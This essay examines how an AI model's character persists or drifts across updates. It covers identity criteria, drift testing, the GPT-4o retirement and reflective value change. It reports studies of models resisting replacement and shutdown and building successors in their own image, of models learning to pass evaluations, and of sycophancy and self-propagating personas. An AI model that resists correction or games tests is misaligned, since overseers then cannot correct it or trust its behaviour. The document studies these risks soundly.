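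A developer could write a more detailed rule, such as adding candour only when a probe detects a mistake. The judgement would then depend on the probe, which someone has to train and check after every update. Capping also pulls a model back towards the assistant its training produced, along with any faults it has. If post-training made the assistant too ready to agree with users, keeping it close to its normal range won't teach it to disagree.

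## When a changed model still has the same character

Developers who restore or steer a model's character use an earlier version as the standard, so they have to decide how much a model can change and still have the same character. Philosophers ask a similar question about people. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on the standing of digital agents, describes two of their answers. One leading view is that someone remains the same person if their psychological characteristics continue and this continuity has the right kind of cause. A rival view is that being the same person depends on the body persisting.

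However, having the same character is different from being the same individual. Twins could have the same character and still be two people, and a person can change a great deal without becoming someone else. Likewise, when one model runs on two servers, there are two running copies with the same character.

### Four criteria

The strictest criterion requires the same weights. A program can check this by comparing two files, but a model fails the test after any update, even one that changes a single weight and none of the model's answers. The criterion is also too lenient, because a model can play many characters with the same weights. The agent Paul, for example, stopped answering as Paul without any change to its weights. According to *Where is the Mind?*, the philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar objection to identifying a user's conversation partner with the model, since one model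 behaves very differently in different contexts.

Another criterion is that the old and new versions have similar dispositions, meaning they behave alike across a wide range of situations. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) suggests a practical version. If an agent keeps its identity from one session to another, an observer should in theory be able to build a classifier that recognises it from its behaviour. Similarity comes in degrees, so whoever applies this criterion has to choose a threshold and the situations to test.

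For memory to be continuous, the later version must be able to recall and use what the earlier one did. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that this is enough to make a lasting individual. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) recounts his comparison of a conversation that passes between copies of a model to a patient who passes from one doctor to another. Sharing clinical notes doesn't make the two doctors one person. The paper replies that two copies of the same model, unlike two doctors, are functional duplicates, but accepts that this reply is weaker when the instances run different models.

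*Where is the Mind?* offers another reply to Birch, which is that a model carries forward far more than the transcript within a conversation. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). But those links consist of activations, so they can't connect a model with its replacement months later.

The last criterion is continued fit to a written specification, such as a constitution. Lambert points out that a public document of intended behaviour lets people tell deliberate choices from mistakes in training. But many characters can fit the same document. A blunt assistant and a gentle one might both satisfy an instruction to be honest and kind, so an assistant could change from one to the other without breaking a rule. And if a model never followed its specification, its continued failure to do so doesn't show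 that its character has changed.

### Testing the criteria on four cases

Whether a model still has the same character depends on the criterion used when the model loses its memory, inherits another model's memory, regains a lost character or changes slowly. The table lists two ways of restoring a character separately because they have different results.

| Case | Same weights | Similar dispositions | Continuous memory | Fit to specification |
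|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wiped, weights kept | Yes | Mostly, unless the memories shaped behaviour | No | Probably |
| New model with the old memory file | No | Needs testing | Yes, as text | Needs testing |
| Character restored by reloading old weights | Yes | Yes, in the same context | Only what text notes have kept since | As good as before |
| Character restored by retraining | No | If the retraining worked | Usually | Needs testing |
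| Slow change over many updates | No | Between neighbouring versions, but perhaps not with the original | Yes | Until a change breaks a rule |

If a company wipes an assistant's memory, a user has to explain everything again but may find the assistant just as patient. The exception is an agent whose notes had come to guide its behaviour. In the simulated social network, swapping agents' memories changed how they behaved about as much as swapping their personas did.

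A new model with the old memory file is closer to Birch's second doctor. It can mention last month's quarrel about the budget, but it may handle the next quarrel differently than the old model would have. Adding a persona file reduces this difference but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

A model can regain a character it lost, so history matters less for character than for individual identity. An assistant that is honest in March, dishonest in April and honest again in May can have the same character in May as in March. Reloading the March weights gives the closest match but removes whatever the model learned in April. Distilling from the March version can keep some of that learning, but the match is imperfect.

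A report on character should therefore count a changed model as having the same character if its dispositions are similar. The specification is a separate check on whether those dispositions are good. Weights are a useful record of a version, and memory matters for an assistant's relationship with its user, but neither is enough to tell whether the assistant is still patient or honest.

### When a model learns a criterion

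A model's view of what it is can affect how it responds to being changed. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" referred to and what would end it. They removed any statement of a wish, intention or value judgement from these dialogues.

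The models then chose how to respond to imagined proposals to change them. Models taught that they were their weights rejected a plan to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models taught that they were their preferences rejected a change of preferences 24 points more often. Resistance to other changes mostly fell.

The models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18% of the time if an unrelated model would. The original models almost never called an identical copy "me".

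The model made these choices in short written scenarios, not while working as an agent. Still, it was trained only on statements about itself, so this is another case of apparently neutral facts changing a model's dispositions. A developer who plans weekly updates has reason not to teach an assistant that changing its weights would end it. Teaching it that its identity consists of its preferences could be just as much of a problem if those preferences later need correcting.

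### Small changes that add up

Slow change is the hardest case because each version can closely resemble the one before it while the last hardly resembles the first. Derek Parfit, a philosopher of personal identity, distinguished direct psychological connections between a person at two times from psychological continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of such connections. A chain may be enough to make a series of models one continuing agent, but it doesn't ensure that the agent keeps its character.

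Let agreement be the share of test situations in which two versions behave the same way. If each update keeps a fraction a of the remaining agreement with the original, then after n updates

agreement with the original = aⁿ

With 99% agreement at each step, 20 updates leave 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. After 52 weekly updates, it is about 59%.

The formula assumes that every update changes a fresh 1% of the situations that still match, and that nothing changes back. If each update altered a different 1% of all the situations, agreement after 20 updates would be 80%. If the updates kept altering the same few situations, agreement could stay near 99%. The step-by-step figure is the same in these cases, so we can't use it to tell how far the model has moved.

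Suppose a company blocks any release that agrees with a reference version less than 95% of the time. If the reference is always the previous version, all 20 updates will pass. If it is the original version, the sixth update will fail because it agrees only 94% of the time.

A fixed reference also makes drift easier to detect. Suppose an assistant asks before deleting files 95% of the time, and this rate falls by one percentage point with every update. Detecting the drop from 95% to 94% takes about 4,200 trials of each version, if the drop has to be twice its standard error. After 20 updates the rate is 75%, and detecting the difference from the original takes about 24 trials of each version.

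Testers who compared single answers would confuse drift with chance. If an unchanged model responds with a question in 90% of runs, two of its runs will match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Testers should therefore first measure how much the original model varies between runs, then compare the two models' rates over repeated runs.

The previous version is still worth testing, because comparing it with the new model shows which update caused a change. It can also reveal a sudden shift that a comparison with the original model would miss. If flattery rises by ten points over several months and one update then cuts it by ten, the new model scores the same as the original, even though that update had a large effect.

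The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a plausible example of how a model can drift without being attacked. A coding assistant refuses a request, and the user says, often truthfully, that it is for authorised security work. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, thousands of such exchanges can teach it to give way whenever someone objects. The Initiative suggests setting limits on how far a model may move from the version evaluators tested, and automatically retesting it when it exceeds them.

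### Tests to keep out of training

Frequent testing creates a problem because the model can learn from the tests. The Initiative warns that a model might learn to pass evaluations, or to behave more cautiously whenever a conversation looks like a test. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* notes that many existing methods of evaluation and alignment assume a model that stays the same.

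Developers need some character tests for everyday use, since they have to find and fix faults. The tests that decide whether to release an update should be separate. In particular, developers should keep these out of training:

- conversations reserved for comparing each version with the original
- scenarios in which doing the right thing costs the model something, such as admitting a mistake that nobody has noticed
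- long conversations and tasks with tools, where character may differ from short chats
- tests of traits that the update was not meant to change

The test conversations must stay out of the training set, the agent's memory and the logs that supply its next update. Examples used for replay can't also serve as tests. Developers also shouldn't try dozens of versions and release whichever scores best on the test conversations, since that selects for performance on the test even though no model trains on it. Rewording some of the questions helps show whether a good score depends on familiar wording.

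Updating a model can change traits that nobody meant to change, so those traits need testing too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. It praised bad ideas and flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Lambert notes that the company's offline evaluations and its comparisons on live users had both missed the problem.

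### The replacement of GPT-4o

The removal of GPT-4o later became the best-known case of users objecting to a change of character. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within about a day.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described dependence on the model for work, and 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another compared using the new model to meeting a new person. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covered Japanese and English comments, also found people mourning a loss of warmth.

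*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign to keep GPT-4o until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Of the 22,879 that gave a clear reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its responses, and only 11% mentioned personalised support and shared history. The study counted at most two reasons per post, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users. Still, the pattern suggests that these people did not see stored history as their main loss.

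The move to GPT-5 was close to the case of a new model with an old memory, and many of these users did not accept the new model as the same companion. It is harder to tell whether their impressions matched the models' behaviour. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 emotional conversations five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A judge model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

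| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. In one scenario, a minor disclosed self-harm, and GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in the models' approach to safety for a loss of empathy.

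That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5, and instructed every model to be warm, which may have hidden differences in their default warmth. An empathy score also may not capture humour, rhythm or the amount of praise, so models that are equally good at acknowledging distress could still have noticeably different manners.

Some of what users missed may have been a trait that OpenAI wanted to reduce. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that GPT-4o answered mundane prompts with gushing praise. It also reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, some users said nobody had ever supported them before. People who get both warmth and flattery from the same assistant can find it hard to tell them apart.

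GPT-4o had also changed before its retirement, in the April update. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On Chalmers's preferred view, the user would still be talking to the same partner because the thread of the conversation continues through such switches, even though the partner's character could change from one reply to the next.

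On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now select a "Friendly" style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. These settings specify a style, but two models with the same settings can still behave differently.

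Users also kept their conversations. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, these conversations and custom assistants built on GPT-4o moved to successors in the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 series. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom assistants until 3 April.

Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, but not every version of it. Wu found that in February OpenAI had removed the changing version that matched ChatGPT's, and had never published a fixed copy of that version. The latest fixed copy of the model dates from November 2024. OpenAI plans to shut down that copy and one from August 2024 on 14 January 2027, along with any fine-tuned models based on them.

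Outsiders have no fixed version of the GPT-4o that many users knew in 2025, so they can't compare a successor with it. Some campaigners want OpenAI to release the weights. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an October proposal to release the trained model without its data or training methods. Published weights would preserve one version exactly, including its weakness at recognising a crisis.

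### Whether character should stay fixed

The flattery and missed crises are good reasons not to freeze a character just because people are attached to it. Experience can also improve a character without replacing its values. A new doctor who cares about patients may still need years to learn when to give bad news directly. An assistant could also learn when a warning helps.

Reflection might improve values too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an assistant's aims can conflict, as when a helpful answer could do harm, and that no instruction covers every new situation. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to endorse its core values after careful thought, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Anthropic also wants to know about any disagreement that remains.

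The same process could reorganise values in unexpected ways. The essay uses researcher Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" to describe an agent coming to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions might conclude that only total welfare matters. That could lead them to care more about animals, but an extreme version that counts only suffering could seem to justify killing everyone to end it.

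A change of belief about the world can have similar effects. Parfit came to think that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and argued from this that people have less reason to favour their own future over other people's welfare. An AI that values conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness doesn't exist. It could then keep caring about people as before, or decide that nothing matters.

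Until recently, a model lost the conclusions it reached in a conversation when that conversation ended. An agent with lasting memory can save them, and agents that share a memory can pass them on. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance per day of writing down a harmful conclusion. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the copies share a memory, all 1,000 may read that note the next day, whereas separate memories would limit its effect to the copy that wrote it.

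Some values may be especially likely to spread. Alex Mallen argues that an AI that wants long-term influence has a motive, which other AIs lack, to pass that aim on to later copies. In some indirect examples, chatbot personas have already persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the personas elsewhere. Hao and Ho found that models with a trained sense of self, when given control over a successor, tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

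One reply is that an agent can reflect on how to do its job without questioning its deepest values. The essay answers that planning often involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so the agent will probably have a habit of questioning goals. It concedes that the agent may never question its most important goals. Its authors are also cautiously optimistic that stronger character training would keep reflection from overturning those goals.

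Readable memories offer a more practical defence, since monitoring software can catch a worrying conclusion before it spreads. They would also show what an agent considers worth remembering, which may reveal its values better than its answers do. But an agent could also reproduce its personality by copying its own files, without stealing any weights. The essay still treats unreadable memories as the greater danger, especially if nothing limits how far updates can move a model from the version developers tested.

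We do not know how often reflection will change a working agent's values, and most of these arguments rest on analogy. That uncertainty is a reason to let some parts of character change more freely than others. An assistant can adapt the length and tone of its replies to a user at little risk. But if it concludes that honesty matters less than it used to think, it should report that conclusion instead of acting on it or saving it for other copies. Developers can then examine the reasons and decide whether to revise the specification.

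When developers approve a change to a model's character, they need a new reference for judging later versions, but the old one remains useful. Suppose an assistant originally criticised 60% of flawed plans, and its developers decide that it should criticise 80%. If a later version criticises 72%, it has improved on the original by 12 points. But if an intermediate version had already reached 80%, the later version has also lost 8 points that the developers meant to keep.
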